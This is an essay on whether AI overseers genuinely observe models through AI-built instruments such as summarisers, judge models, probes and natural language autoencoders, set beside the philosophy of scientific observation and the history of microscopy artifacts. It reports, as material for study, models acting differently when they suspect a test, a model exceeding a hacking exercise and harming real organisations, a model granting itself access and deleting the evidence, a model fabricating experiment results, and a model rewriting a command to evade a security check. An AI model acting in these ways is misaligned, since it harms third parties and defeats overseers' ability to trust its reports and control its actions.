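# When overseers can trust what they perceive through AI-built instruments

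## What do overseers see when AI tools do the looking?

An overseer of an AI system is a person responsible for judging whether the system behaves acceptably. Some overseers work for the company that built it, others for governments or independent testing groups. Increasingly, their instruments are themselves AI models, which summarise the system's logs, grade its conduct or put its internal numbers into English. These overseers face a problem similar to that of early microscopists, who had to work out which of the shapes they saw belonged to the specimen and which came from the lens or the dye. Philosophers still argue about when looking through an instrument counts as observing.

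The systems in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, trained to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Further training turns it into an assistant that can converse, write code and operate a computer. Developers design the training process but don't write these abilities in by hand. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

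### Did the model take it for a test?

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report of test results, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.1. (The version for general use, Fable 5.1, is the same model with more safeguards.) The *System Card* (2026) describes one conversation from the company's automated tests, in which a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many simulated months. When the user asked it to make major life decisions, the model declined and kept pointing them back to a therapist and to the people in their life.

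That is good conduct, but an overseer also has reason to ask whether the model took the user for a real person or took the whole situation for a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test, stated or not, "evaluation awareness". "Recognition" and "belief" here loosely mean some internal state that differs between tests and real use and can change what the model does.

People test a model to learn how it will behave when nobody is testing it, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), reports a small experiment on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line at the top of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the older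 Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an overseer who had seen only the 7% would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without that line.

Mistakes in the other direction can be worse. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too.

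### What the overseer might have to go on

In the case of the dependent user, an overseer with the raw transcript would see every message and the reasoning text that the model wrote before its replies. Neither the prompts nor the model's outputs mention a grader. The closest they come is much later in the conversation, when the visible reasoning briefly considers whether the scenario is a roleplay or a consistency test. The transcript is a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs, but it can omit something the model recognized and never put into words. Anthropic researchers make this point on the company's Alignment Science Blog. They add that if a model is asked afterwards whether a transcript looked realistic, its answer is hard to interpret because nobody knows how well calibrated models are on that question. The hacking incident gives some support to this concern, since Järviniemi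 and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Few overseers will read months of simulated chat, so many will start from an AI summary. A summary might read, "The assistant treated a dependent user with care, declined to take major decisions for them, and recommended professional help." All of that could be true, yet the summary leaves out the passage about a roleplay, which has little to do with how the model treated the user. An overseer who suspects an error can check the transcript, but an omission gives them no reason to look. Anthropic's pre-release audit included a step of this kind. An AI investigator searched transcripts for gaps between the model's internal states and its words. Claude then sorted the findings into clusters for people to review, so the reviewers did not see anything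 the investigator had passed over.

To avoid relying on words at all, the overseer needs information from inside the model. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network passes a long list of numbers, called an activation, to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe for test awareness from only 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was worded for ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other for a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). For each pair, they took the activation at the last token of the ordinary prompt and subtracted the activation at the last token of the test prompt. They averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction *v*. A new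 prompt with activation *a* gets the score *a* · *v*, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high score means the prompt looks like ordinary use, and a low score means it looks like a test.

Across six openly available models, the probe distinguished real users' prompts from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value just above 0.7 still puts almost three pairs in ten in the wrong order. At several other layers, the probe did worse than chance. An overseer who receives only the final score sees neither the choice of layer nor the 16 pairs behind it. The overseer also can't tell what else the direction might track, since real chats and benchmark questions differ in subject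 and style as well as in purpose. The researchers compared their probe with a random direction, which shows that not just any direction would work, but a direction that tracked style would pass that comparison too.

A deeper gap is that the researchers had ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the instrument under test, for where each prompt came from but not for whether the model had recognised it as a test. To assess recognition, they used a second instrument, asking another language model, GPT-5.4, to judge each output and rate from 0 to 3 how far it showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs got a zero. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never reached 0.19 in either direction, and for four of the six models its peak fell below that of a random direction. An overseer using the probe would have picked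 out different conversations from one using the judge. The probe does measure something connected with test awareness, since the models' outputs voiced more awareness when the researchers pushed activations toward the test-like end of the direction, but we can't tell from its score exactly what it measures.

A probe also detects only what someone built it to detect. A sparse autoencoder lets a researcher see which concepts are present in an activation without naming them in advance. It breaks the activation into a few components, each meant to stand for one concept. Researchers turned to such tools because single neurons, the network's smallest working parts, often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. But experts still have to interpret the components. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), gives the overseer a paragraph to read. One language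 model turns the activation into text, and a second rebuilds the activation from that text.

In the conversation with the dependent user, the NLA's text at several tokens described the exchange as a graded exercise, calling it "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated" in one place and "a reward-model scoring example" in another (a reward model grades answers during training). The text is equally fluent whether or not a given phrase has any basis in the activation, so the overseer can't tell from the wording alone whether this apparent answer is right. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows an explanation that reported the words "Wearing my white jacket" in a passage that did not contain them. The overseer can catch that kind of error by rereading the passage, but a false claim about how the model privately interpreted a conversation is much harder to catch.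 Anthropic looks for recurring themes and seeks corroboration by other methods before fully trusting a finding. The system card also discloses that the activations came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 and not from the model that Anthropic released, which a reader could not tell from the quoted phrases alone.

An overseer may instead receive only a verdict. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator model puts the model under study through about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scores the results on several dozen dimensions. One of these, "verbalized evaluation awareness", covers only suspicions that the model voices. For the next release, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also reported scores from an audit in which the investigator had tools for reading the model's internals, again with an AI judge. In that audit, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against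 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the prevalence of such awareness is still unclear, and the scoring scale supports this complaint. A score of 6 requires readouts of the internals that connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence and awareness that doesn't affect what the model does, so the 43% excludes every case in which the model recognised the test but behaved no differently.

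A judge's instructions can change its verdicts as much as the scale can. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt, a sensible precaution that must account for some of those zeros. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises the more basic objection that the AI questioning the model in the automated audit and the AI grading it are both Claude Mythos 5. He thinks this can't be fixed. Anthropic's list of seven blind spots in the audit does not include this problem.

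### Why overseers use these tools anyway

Overseers use AI tools partly because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts for the Mythos 5.1 assessment, and its experts read hundreds of them, at most about one in twenty. A single audit session can contain dozens of conversations.

More readers would help with transcripts but not with activations, which are a new list of numbers at every layer for every token that no one can read unaided. Activations sometimes bear on what a transcript leaves open. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes NLAs as common in pre-release audits and gives an example. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself access rights it did not have, then removed the evidence. A reader of the transcript could think the model was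 just tidying up, but the NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

The tools have produced figures for test awareness that transcripts could not. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of awareness in the NLA text 16% of the time, though the model never voiced it. The figure was 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The low figure suggests that the tool does not simply find suspicion everywhere. Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

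### Two senses of "AI-built"

An AI-built instrument may work by running a trained model, as the summariser, the judge and the NLA do, or it may be an ordinary program that an AI system wrote. Suppose an overseer asks a model for a script that searches ten thousand transcripts for the words "grader" and "evaluation" and prints a count. It hardly matters who wrote the script, because the overseer, or a programmer working for the overseer, can read it line by line and run it on a transcript with known contents. They can also see that it will miss "is someone scoring this?", which contains neither word.

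The system card describes a real fault of this legible kind, whoever wrote the program. A security check that matched commands against a text pattern had broken down and was blocking all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not detect it, but another safeguard stopped the command. Anyone who reads the pattern can work out which commands it will miss.

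Trained instruments mostly don't allow this. Their code may be short and public, but it only specifies how to combine numbers that came out of training. When an NLA prints "a reward-model scoring example", there is no line of code an overseer could read to find out why. This is usually called opacity, meaning that a user cannot inspect or follow the steps that matter. A probe is partly opaque. Its arithmetic is easy to recompute, but the direction it uses came out of a trained network, and only experiments can establish what that direction stands for. Many instruments combine ordinary code with a trained model, as when an AI writes a program that sends each transcript to a judge model and tallies the replies. By reading that program, the overseer can learn what the judge was asked, but not how it reached its replies. Ordinary programs can also grow too long for anyone to read in practice,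 but only for lack of time, whereas nobody yet knows how to read most trained models.

### Observing or taking a tool's word

When an overseer looks at an AI system through an AI-built instrument, what has to be true for the overseer to be observing the system, rather than accepting the instrument's description of it on trust?

A working definition of observation is learning about a thing through a process that responds to the thing itself and whose errors the observer has some way to catch. An artifact is a feature of an instrument's output that comes from the instrument or the preparation, and that someone mistakes for a feature of the thing observed. Deference is believing something because a source says so, without being able to check it another way. Deference is often reasonable, and most people defer to their doctors, but its reliability depends on how reliable the source is.

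In another session in the system card, an overseer can check only part of what a single paragraph of NLA text indicates. Mythos 5.1 had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA's text at those tokens indicated that the model had never run the experiment and was inventing the story. The session had no tools for running code, so the overseer can confirm from the transcript that no run took place, but not that the model registered that it was inventing the story.

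The overseer has even less evidence in the case of the dependent user. The phrase about a scoring example may reflect a state of the model. But the conversation really was a test, and an NLA that responded to test-like material directly could have produced the same words regardless of how the model interpreted that material. The words would then be an artifact. An overseer who accepts them only because the tool produced them is deferring to the tool, even if they are true.

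## When does looking through an instrument count as observing?

On the working definition, observation requires a process that responds to the thing observed and a way for the observer to catch errors in that process. The definition doesn't mention the human senses. Bas van Fraassen, who helped revive empiricism in the philosophy of science, would call this omission a mistake.

### What the unaided senses could detect

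Van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) defends constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his definition, which says that science aims to give us "empirically adequate" theories and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if what it implies about observable things and events is true. So a chemist can rely on the theory of electrons and remain agnostic about whether electrons exist.

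The view needs a line between the observable and the unobservable, and van Fraassen draws it at what human beings could perceive without instruments. Jupiter's moons are observable, even though Galileo needed a telescope to see them, because a traveller who got close enough could see them with the naked eye. Electrons are unobservable because nobody could see one unaided at any distance. In a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave trails of droplets, a physicist observes the trail but only detects the particle. A jet also leaves a vapour trail, but the jet itself is observable.

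Critics find the line arbitrary because windowpanes, spectacles, binoculars and microscopes form a continuum with no obvious place to draw it. Van Fraassen answers that "observable" is vague, like most useful words, and that a vague word is fine as long as it has clear cases on both sides. The line does depend on facts about human bodies, but so does experience as empiricists understand it, since they mean the experience of creatures with such bodies.

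In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), van Fraassen asks whether a microscope is a window into a world too small for the eye or an engine that produces something new, an image everyone can see. If it is an engine, theories have to account for the image as they do for any other phenomenon. He compares the image to a rainbow. Several people can see a rainbow at once and photograph it, so it isn't a private hallucination, but no coloured arch hangs in the sky, and people standing in different places would locate it differently. A tree's reflection in a lake is easier to treat as a picture of something, because anyone can look at the tree and compare, whereas nobody can check a microscope image against a bacterium by eye. John Norton, a philosopher of science who rejects van Fraassen's view, quotes a passage in *Constructive empiricism* where van Fraassen admits that we can think of the microscope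 image, but not the rainbow, as the image of a similarly structured object. Van Fraassen calls this difference "important but irrelevant for my point".

It is irrelevant because van Fraassen isn't denying that cells exist. Kusch (2015) describes his position as agnosticism about whether microscopic observation is veridical, and notes that *Scientific Representation* (2008) reprints most of the 2001 discussion. Van Fraassen claims only that someone can believe in the image and suspend judgement about what lies behind it without being irrational, which is hard to refute because it is so modest.

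Objecting to van Fraassen's rainbow example does little to undermine his agnosticism. *Somewhere over the... what?* argues that rainbows are events, not images in the representing sense. If so, van Fraassen loses his best example of an image without an original, but he can do without it. Khalili (2024), in *Causation and Realism*, challenges the agnosticism directly. Khalili argues that an instrument's readings count as empirical evidence because the object under study causes them, so an empiricist who values the evidence while declining to believe in its causes is incoherent. But this argument builds the causal link into the meaning of "empirical", and van Fraassen would not accept that meaning. An agnostic might be persuaded by something that people can do with a microscope but not with a rainbow.

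### Learning to see by doing

Ian Hacking thought that philosophers had argued about microscopes without finding out how they work. His paper "Do We See Through a Microscope?" (1981), which became a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), explains that even the ordinary light microscope is not just a stronger magnifying glass, contrary to what most people suppose. Fine detail in a specimen diffracts light, scattering it into beams at different angles, and the lens has to collect enough of these beams to form an image of the detail. Hacking supposes that nobody understood the instrument before the physicist Ernst Abbe (1840–1905). One president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded from Abbe's work that we do not see through a microscope after all.

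Hacking looks instead at how people learn to use a microscope. Beginners can make out very little, and they become skilled by moving the slide, changing the focus, staining the specimen and interfering with it. His best example is microinjection. Operators watch a fine glass needle they made by hand pierce a cell wall, then watch fluid leave its tip as they turn a screw on a plunger large enough to see with the naked eye. A clumsy push bursts the cell. George Berkeley argued in the eighteenth century that people learn to see depth by moving about and touching things, and Hacking thinks microscopists learn in much the same way. Doing things to the specimen also teaches them which visible features belong to it and which come from the preparation or the instrument.

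An operator can put a needle into a cell seen through a microscope, but not into a rainbow. Van Fraassen can still reply that the operator has seen only the image of a needle entering the image of a cell. But the operator holds one end of the apparatus, so the agnostic has to suspend judgement about the needle somewhere along its length. This position is awkward but coherent. Hacking also argues from the agreement of microscopes that work on different physical principles.

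Hacking used the appeal to intervention elsewhere to argue that things too small to see are real, with the slogan that if you can spray them, they are real. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, finds the argument elusive and distinguishes five readings of it. On one of them, experimenters can't help treating whatever they use as real. Hacking worried that this might be only a habit of mind that goes with being a good experimenter. He answered that experimenters don't believe in every entity their theories mention, only in the ones they manipulate. Miller is unconvinced, since the habit might extend to exactly those things that an experimenter takes to be tools. Handling an instrument with confidence may produce conviction whether or not the conviction is right. Someone using a microinjector has more than confidence to go on, because the cell can fail to do what they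 expect.

Intervening on an object also can't be a general requirement for observing it. Miller notes that Hacking's realism covers electrons and photons but not neutrinos or black holes. If observation required intervention, most of what astronomers call observation wouldn't count.

### Neutrinos from inside the Sun

Dudley Shapere's main example was such a case. In "The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy" (1982), he asked why astrophysicists said they could observe the core of the Sun directly, although nobody was looking at anything. They relied on neutrinos, particles that stream out of the nuclear reactions in the Sun's core and pass through almost everything. To detect them, the chemist Raymond Davis had filled a tank with about 100,000 gallons of dry-cleaning fluid and put it nearly a mile down a South Dakota gold mine, where rock kept out most other radiation. A few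 times a week, a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the tank into a radioactive argon atom. Davis flushed out the argon with helium and counted the decays.

Shapere defends the astrophysicists' way of talking. For him, an object is directly observed if an appropriate receptor receives information from it and that information travels to the receptor without interference. Light from the Sun's core fails this standard because matter absorbs and re-emits it over many thousands of years before any of it escapes, so the light that reaches an eye carries information mainly about the Sun's outer layers. A neutrino from the core arrives about eight minutes after it leaves. Shapere treats the eye as one receptor among others, and current physics determines which receptors are appropriate and which channels are free of interference. This reverses van Fraassen's ranking, because scientists can directly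 observe the Sun's core with the tank but not with the eye.

In Shapere's example, Davis kept finding only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted. In 2001 and 2002, physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada showed why. Neutrinos change type on their way from the Sun's core to the Earth, and Davis's chlorine could catch only one type. There had been interference along the way, which nobody knew when Shapere wrote in 1982. Read strictly, Shapere's definition would imply that Davis had not directly observed the core. It seems more sensible to allow interference that the observer can correct for, but then whether something counts as direct observation depends heavily on what the observer knows about the channel. Davis could check his chemistry by adding a known amount of argon to the tank and measuring how much he got back. He had no such check on the ninety-three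 million miles between the Sun and the Earth, so he could not tell from his count whether the shortfall came from the Sun or from something that happened to the neutrinos on the way.

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Paul Humphreys describes how instruments go beyond the senses. A telescope extends sight, a sonar display converts sound into an image, and other instruments detect properties, such as magnetism, that no human sense can. He argues that people can trust an instrument beyond the reach of their senses because its range overlaps with theirs. They test it on things they can also see, find that it gets them right, and notice that nothing about the instrument changes at the point where the eye fails. This is a good argument for a telescope. It is weaker for a microscope, because diffraction matters more as the details get smaller. It can't be made directly for an instrument that detects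 what no sense can, because the overlap then has to be with another instrument.

Norton's *Experience Generalized* (2025) argues that experience need not involve the senses. On this account, experience has authority because it gives people a physically continuous connection with the part of the world that interests them, and eyes and noses were once the best available means of making that connection. The chemist James Marsh's 1836 test for arsenic needed a trained analyst to notice a whitish flame and a smell of garlic. Automatic analysers now do the same work without relying on human senses. As a young engineer in an oil refinery, Norton had to make sure that no hydrogen remained in a vessel before oxygen went in, because a mistake could have blown up the unit. Hydrogen has no smell, so Norton took gas samples to a laboratory.

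Norton criticises Hacking for measuring microscopes against ordinary sight, which is itself prone to illusions. An instrument's output needn't resemble what it is used to observe. On one kind of early radar screen, the height of a blip gave the distance to a ship or aircraft, and the operator read its direction from where the antenna pointed. In ptychography, a microscopist records many overlapping blurs, which an algorithm combines into a clear picture that no one could have seen through the lens. Norton's criticism fits the question in Hacking's title better than his answer, since injecting a cell is hardly a test of whether the view is lifelike, but it does remove any reason to insist that instruments produce pictures.

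Physical continuity alone is too weak a test, though. Suppose a neighbour telephones to say that a house is on fire. Light from the fire reached the neighbour's eyes, signals passed through the neighbour's brain, and sound and electricity carried the message to the listener, with no gap in the chain. Most of us would say that the listener has heard about the fire but has not observed it. When Norton discusses images, he also requires that the process faithfully reflect the object's properties and that we be able to distinguish those properties from artifacts. A truthful neighbour could meet at least the first requirement. If the telephone call differs from the radar screen, the difference has to do with what the chain passes through.

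### Photographs, paintings and a machine that prints words

Kendall Walton, who came to that difference from the philosophy of art, claims in *Transparent Pictures* (1984) that photographs are transparent, meaning that someone who looks at a photograph of a dead relative literally sees the relative. Pepp, in *On Pictorially Mediated Mind-Object Relations*, describes the case for this as a slippery slope. People see things through windows, spectacles and mirrors, so, the argument goes, they can also see things through closed-circuit television, and therefore through a broadcast, a recording or a still photograph. Anyone who accepts the first cases but rejects the last has to say which step fails and why.

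Walton holds that we see things through photographs but not through paintings. Both a photograph and a careful portrait depend on the scene: if the sitter had been smiling, the picture would have shown a smile. In the portrait, this dependence runs through the painter's beliefs. A painter who misses a smile leaves it out, and one who hallucinates a smile paints it. The camera records what is in front of it whatever the photographer thinks is there. Painters had been painting galloping horses for centuries, but their pictures could show only what they believed about the gallop. When the railway magnate Leland Stanford wanted to know whether a galloping horse ever has all four hooves off the ground, he went to the photographer Eadweard Muybridge.

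So the dependence must hold even when everyone's beliefs stay fixed. Walton presents this condition as necessary for seeing, but doesn't claim it is sufficient. Edwin Martin objected that seismographs, footprints, and photographs too badly focused to show anything are just as mechanical, yet we plainly don't see earthquakes or burglars through them. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton sets out this objection and asks what ordinary photographs have that these lack. His original paper already contained part of an answer, in a thought experiment that later writers mostly overlooked.

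A machine could detect the light from a scene and print an accurate description of it in words. The description would depend on the scene and not on anyone's beliefs, but someone reading it still wouldn't see the scene. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus, 2023) recounts Walton's explanation, which is that descriptions and pictures invite different mistakes. Readers mix up things whose names are similar, so "a house is easily confused with a horse or a hearse", and a cat with a cot. People looking at things directly or in a picture mix up things that look similar, such as houses and barns or cats and puppies. Magnus's blog post *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx* (2022) gives more of Walton's examples of confused words, such as "madam" and "madman".

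Two photographs that are easily mistaken for each other generally show similar scenes. Cohen and Meskin, in *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, call this the preservation of real similarity relations and list it among Walton's conditions. Printed English lacks this property. "House" and "horse" are easy to confuse on the page but describe things with little in common, while "house" and "barn" look nothing alike and describe similar buildings. So someone who misjudges a photograph has usually still learned roughly what was there, but someone who misreads one letter may be entirely wrong about what was described.

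### Does the criterion hold up?

Walton has two conditions, one about beliefs and one about mistakes, and critics have mostly attacked the first. Yetter-Chappell (2017), in *Seeing through eyes, mirrors, shadows and pictures*, imagines a painter called Harold who has a perfect visual memory and no imagination. Harold can't paint a flower pink if he believes it is yellow, and his beliefs about how things look are always right. Everything in his paintings passes through his beliefs, yet they are indistinguishable from photographs and would have been different if the scene had been different. If a photograph lets people see the scene, why wouldn't an identical picture by Harold? In a variant, the people of New Jersey carry out the steps of a digital camera, person by person. It would be strange if the finished picture stopped being a way to see because people had done the processing.

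I find no good reply to Harold — and

Walton's condition may not need one, because Harold is so unlike any real painter. We know that his pictures are faithful only because the story says so. When an actual painter works from beliefs, wishes, guesses and lies can get into the picture, and a viewer can't tell from the canvas whether they have. Harold's case shows that these problems, which usually accompany beliefs, disqualify a process, rather than the beliefs themselves.

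Another objection concerns location. Someone who sees a cup on a table also sees roughly where it is, whereas a photograph doesn't show where its subject is now. Cohen and Meskin therefore hold that seeing requires a process that reliably provides information about where the object is relative to the viewer. Mirrors and telescopes meet this requirement, but photographs don't. Yetter-Chappell answers by imagining a patient whose detachable artificial eyes send their signals to the brain by radio. A friend steals the eyes overnight and leaves them on a kitchen table. The patient wakes up seeing a strange kitchen, with no idea where it is, but has surely not gone blind. Whoever is right about the word "see", location can't be essential to observation in the sciences, because Davis's tank recorded no direction.

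The condition about mistakes may well define the limits of seeing, but it doesn't define the limits of observing. If a laboratory replaces a thermometer's mercury column with a digital display, the likely mistakes change. Someone reading the column in a hurry might take 31 degrees for 32, while someone reading the display might take 31 for 81 because the numerals have similar shapes. But the sensor is the same and depends on the temperature in the same way, so it would be absurd to say that the laboratory had stopped observing temperatures. Walton didn't insist on the word, and suggested that one could speak instead of being "in contact with" things.

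It helps observers know which mistakes to expect. A misread numeral is easy to catch with a second look, but mistakes inside the machine are harder to catch, as an example from Magnus shows. Asked for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat, an image generator produced a recognisable Lincoln. The likeness depended on how Lincoln looked, through the photographs in the training data, and not on Magnus's beliefs about his face. On the belief condition alone, the picture belongs with photographs. But when Magnus typed "Ehbruham Lynkon", the resemblance mostly vanished, whereas misspelling a person's name doesn't change how they look in a photograph. One misspelt prompt is a small demonstration, but it shows how errors that depend on wording can get into an image that looks like a photograph.

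A natural language autoencoder is close to Walton's machine, with an activation in place of a scene. The tool might confuse phrases that often occur together in text, even where the internal states they describe are quite different, though its reader is unlikely to confuse similarly spelled words such as "graded" and "grated". A probe is more like the mercury column. Because the direction *v* in Heidari and colleagues' probe has length one, the scores of two activations can never differ by more than the distance between the activations, so a small change in an activation can't produce a large change in the score. Very different activations can share a score, just as very different rooms can share a temperature. That does no harm if the score measures one definite property, but it remains uncertain whether that probe's score does.

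### Where the accounts agree and where they part

These philosophers would all agree that an instrument's output has to depend on the thing observed, so that a relevant difference in the thing would have made a difference to the output. A stuck gauge fails this condition even when its reading happens to be correct. Naked-eye perception meets the condition, and van Fraassen does not object to it. None of them requires perfect accuracy. Yetter-Chappell points out that we still see a straight stick in water even though it looks bent.

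These accounts disagree about whether the observer must be able to tell when things have gone wrong. Cohen and Meskin think seeing doesn't require this, because a sceptic who doubts everything still sees the carnation in front of her. Hacking, Shapere and Norton are concerned with observation as evidence, and they require practice at telling artifacts from structure, knowledge of the channel, or both. The stricter requirement is the relevant one for overseers, because other people rely on their verdicts.

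Of these philosophers, only van Fraassen limits observation to what the unaided senses could perceive. Nobody could perceive an activation that way, so he would treat an NLA's text as a new phenomenon that anyone can read, not as a view into the model. This is a sound starting point for an overseer. Anyone can check that the tool printed "a reward-model scoring example", but saying that the model took the conversation for a test is a further claim. A follower of van Fraassen could choose between tools without making such claims, by comparing how well they predict the model's visible behavior. That would be enough for some of an overseer's purposes.

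Hacking offers a way to go further, which is to intervene on the thing observed, as a microscopist does with a needle. Overseers are better placed to do this than astronomers, who can't stir the Sun's core. Researchers can change a model's activations and watch what happens to its behaviour, as Heidari and colleagues did with their probe's direction, and this is at least the beginning of such intervention.

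The dispute about beliefs matters most when the instrument is a language model. If Walton is right, an overseer would need to know whether the model has beliefs about what it describes, and philosophers are far from agreeing on that. The overseer could set that question aside if Yetter-Chappell is right, and test how strictly the output tracks its object instead.

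## How did microscopists find out which structures were artifacts?

Hacking's operator works on a living cell and can watch it burst, but for most of the history of microscopy, people looked at specimens they had killed, soaked in chemicals and sliced. They could not watch those specimens respond, so arguments about which structures had existed in the living specimen sometimes went on for decades.

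### Globules in every tissue

In the early nineteenth century, several respected observers reported that all animal tissues consisted of tiny globules. In 1823, the French naturalist Henri Milne-Edwards gave their diameter as about 1/300 of a millimetre, regardless of the tissue or animal. The reports supported one another, and a common building block for all animal life was the sort of thing naturalists hoped to find.

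Their microscopes had two faults. A simple glass lens bends light more strongly at its rim than near its centre, so the rays from one point of the specimen don't all meet at one point in the image. It also bends blue light more than red, which puts coloured fringes around things. The Science Museum, in *The first achromatic microscope made for J.J. Lister by James Smith*, asks readers to imagine a cell with a coloured edge and decide whether the edge is really there. When both faults are bad enough, almost any speck or irregularity looks like a round spot with a halo. The size of the spot depends largely on the lens, which would explain why the globules measured the same everywhere.

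Joseph Jackson Lister, an English wine merchant who worked on lenses in his spare time, reduced these faults by combining crown glass with flint glass, which spreads colours by a different amount. The combination brought red and blue light to the same focus (Hektoen International, 2023). James Smith built him a microscope on this plan in 1826. Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin then used corrected lenses to examine blood and a range of tissues. They reported in *Notice of some microscopic observations of the blood and animal tissues* (1827) that red blood cells, whose shape had long been disputed, were discs hollowed on both sides. They looked for the globules in the tissues and did not find them. Muscle consisted of long fibres crossed by fine, regular lines. Brain tissue did contain small particles, but these varied in shape and size, and the two men suspected that they came from the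 tissue falling apart.

The lines across the muscle fibres matter because they showed that the new microscope revealed finer detail than the old ones in the same places where those had shown globules. If it had shown only a blank there, a believer in the globules could have said that it was less sensitive. The universal globule lost most of its support within a few years, although some observers went on reporting it into the 1830s.

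Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the lenses. Some old microscopes give better images than their reputation suggests, and observers who expected to see globules may have drawn them. Tissue that has begun to decay also breaks up into particles. If those explanations are partly right, Lister's lenses removed one cause of the error, and he and Hodgkin avoided others by working carefully.

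### Golgi's network

In April 1898 Camillo Golgi, a professor at Pavia, told the local medical society that he had seen a fine network inside nerve cells, separate from the nucleus and the outer membrane. He used a version of a stain he had invented in 1873. The microscopist hardens a block of tissue in potassium dichromate and then soaks it in silver nitrate, and dark silver chromate forms inside some of the cells. The stain blackens only about 1% to 5% of nerve cells, apparently at random. Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro (2009), in *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"*, write that the reasons are still unknown.

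The network inside the cell was even harder to stain than the cell itself. Golgi published only after his assistant Emilio Veratti had also found it and Golgi himself could stain it reliably in certain brain cells of the barn owl. His rival Santiago Ramón y Cajal later recalled seeing something similar in a young rabbit's brain in 1891 or 1892. Cajal repeatedly failed to reproduce the reaction and decided it would be wrong to announce something nobody could confirm. Histologists outside Pavia had so much trouble with Golgi's method that they joked about the miraculous "water of Pavia". Still, Friedrich Kopsch confirmed the network with an osmium stain in 1902, Golgi's students found it in gland cells, and by 1914 Cajal considered it a constant feature of all living cells.

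The doubters had good reasons too. Nobody could see the network in a living cell, and the stain that revealed it also coloured many other things, as Farquhar and Palade (1998) point out in *The Golgi apparatus*. Kondo and Hipkaeo (2025) write in *Lessons from Literature of Prominent Pioneers in the Early Days* that some doubters thought the metal in the stain settled on different structures in different kinds of cell. On that view, "the Golgi apparatus" was a name for whatever the metal settled on. By 1927 critics had produced similar networks artificially. In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude, two of the founders of cell biology, argued that the apparatus was made up of myelin figures, which are layered shapes that certain fats form when they meet water. They thought these figures arose while the microscopist was preparing the cell.

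The first electron microscopes did not settle the matter. Their electron beams penetrated so little that a specimen could be no more than about 0.08 micrometres thick, and the cutting machines of the time could not slice thinner than about 1 micrometre. So in 1945 Keith Porter, Claude and a colleague looked at the thin outer parts of whole cells grown in a dish. They saw dark bodies, often near the nucleus, and identified them as the Golgi apparatus by their size, position and apparent affinity for osmium. But the osmium had made the bodies so dense that nobody could see what was inside them.

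Within ten years microscopists had gentler chemicals for preserving cells, plastics to hold them and machines that could cut thin enough slices. Palade himself did much of the testing that improved the preservation. In the new sections Albert Dalton and Marie Felix, and independently Fritiof Sjöstrand and Viggo Hanzon, saw a stack of curved, smooth membranes with small hollow bodies around it. The stack lay in the part of the cell where Golgi's stain had shown the network. Kondo and Hipkaeo note that osmium collected in the flat parts of the stack. This linked the stack to the stained network, which a sceptic could otherwise still have called an artifact. By the mid-1950s, more than fifty years after Golgi announced the apparatus, hardly anyone doubted that it was real. Palade later showed that newly made proteins pass through it on their way out of the cell.

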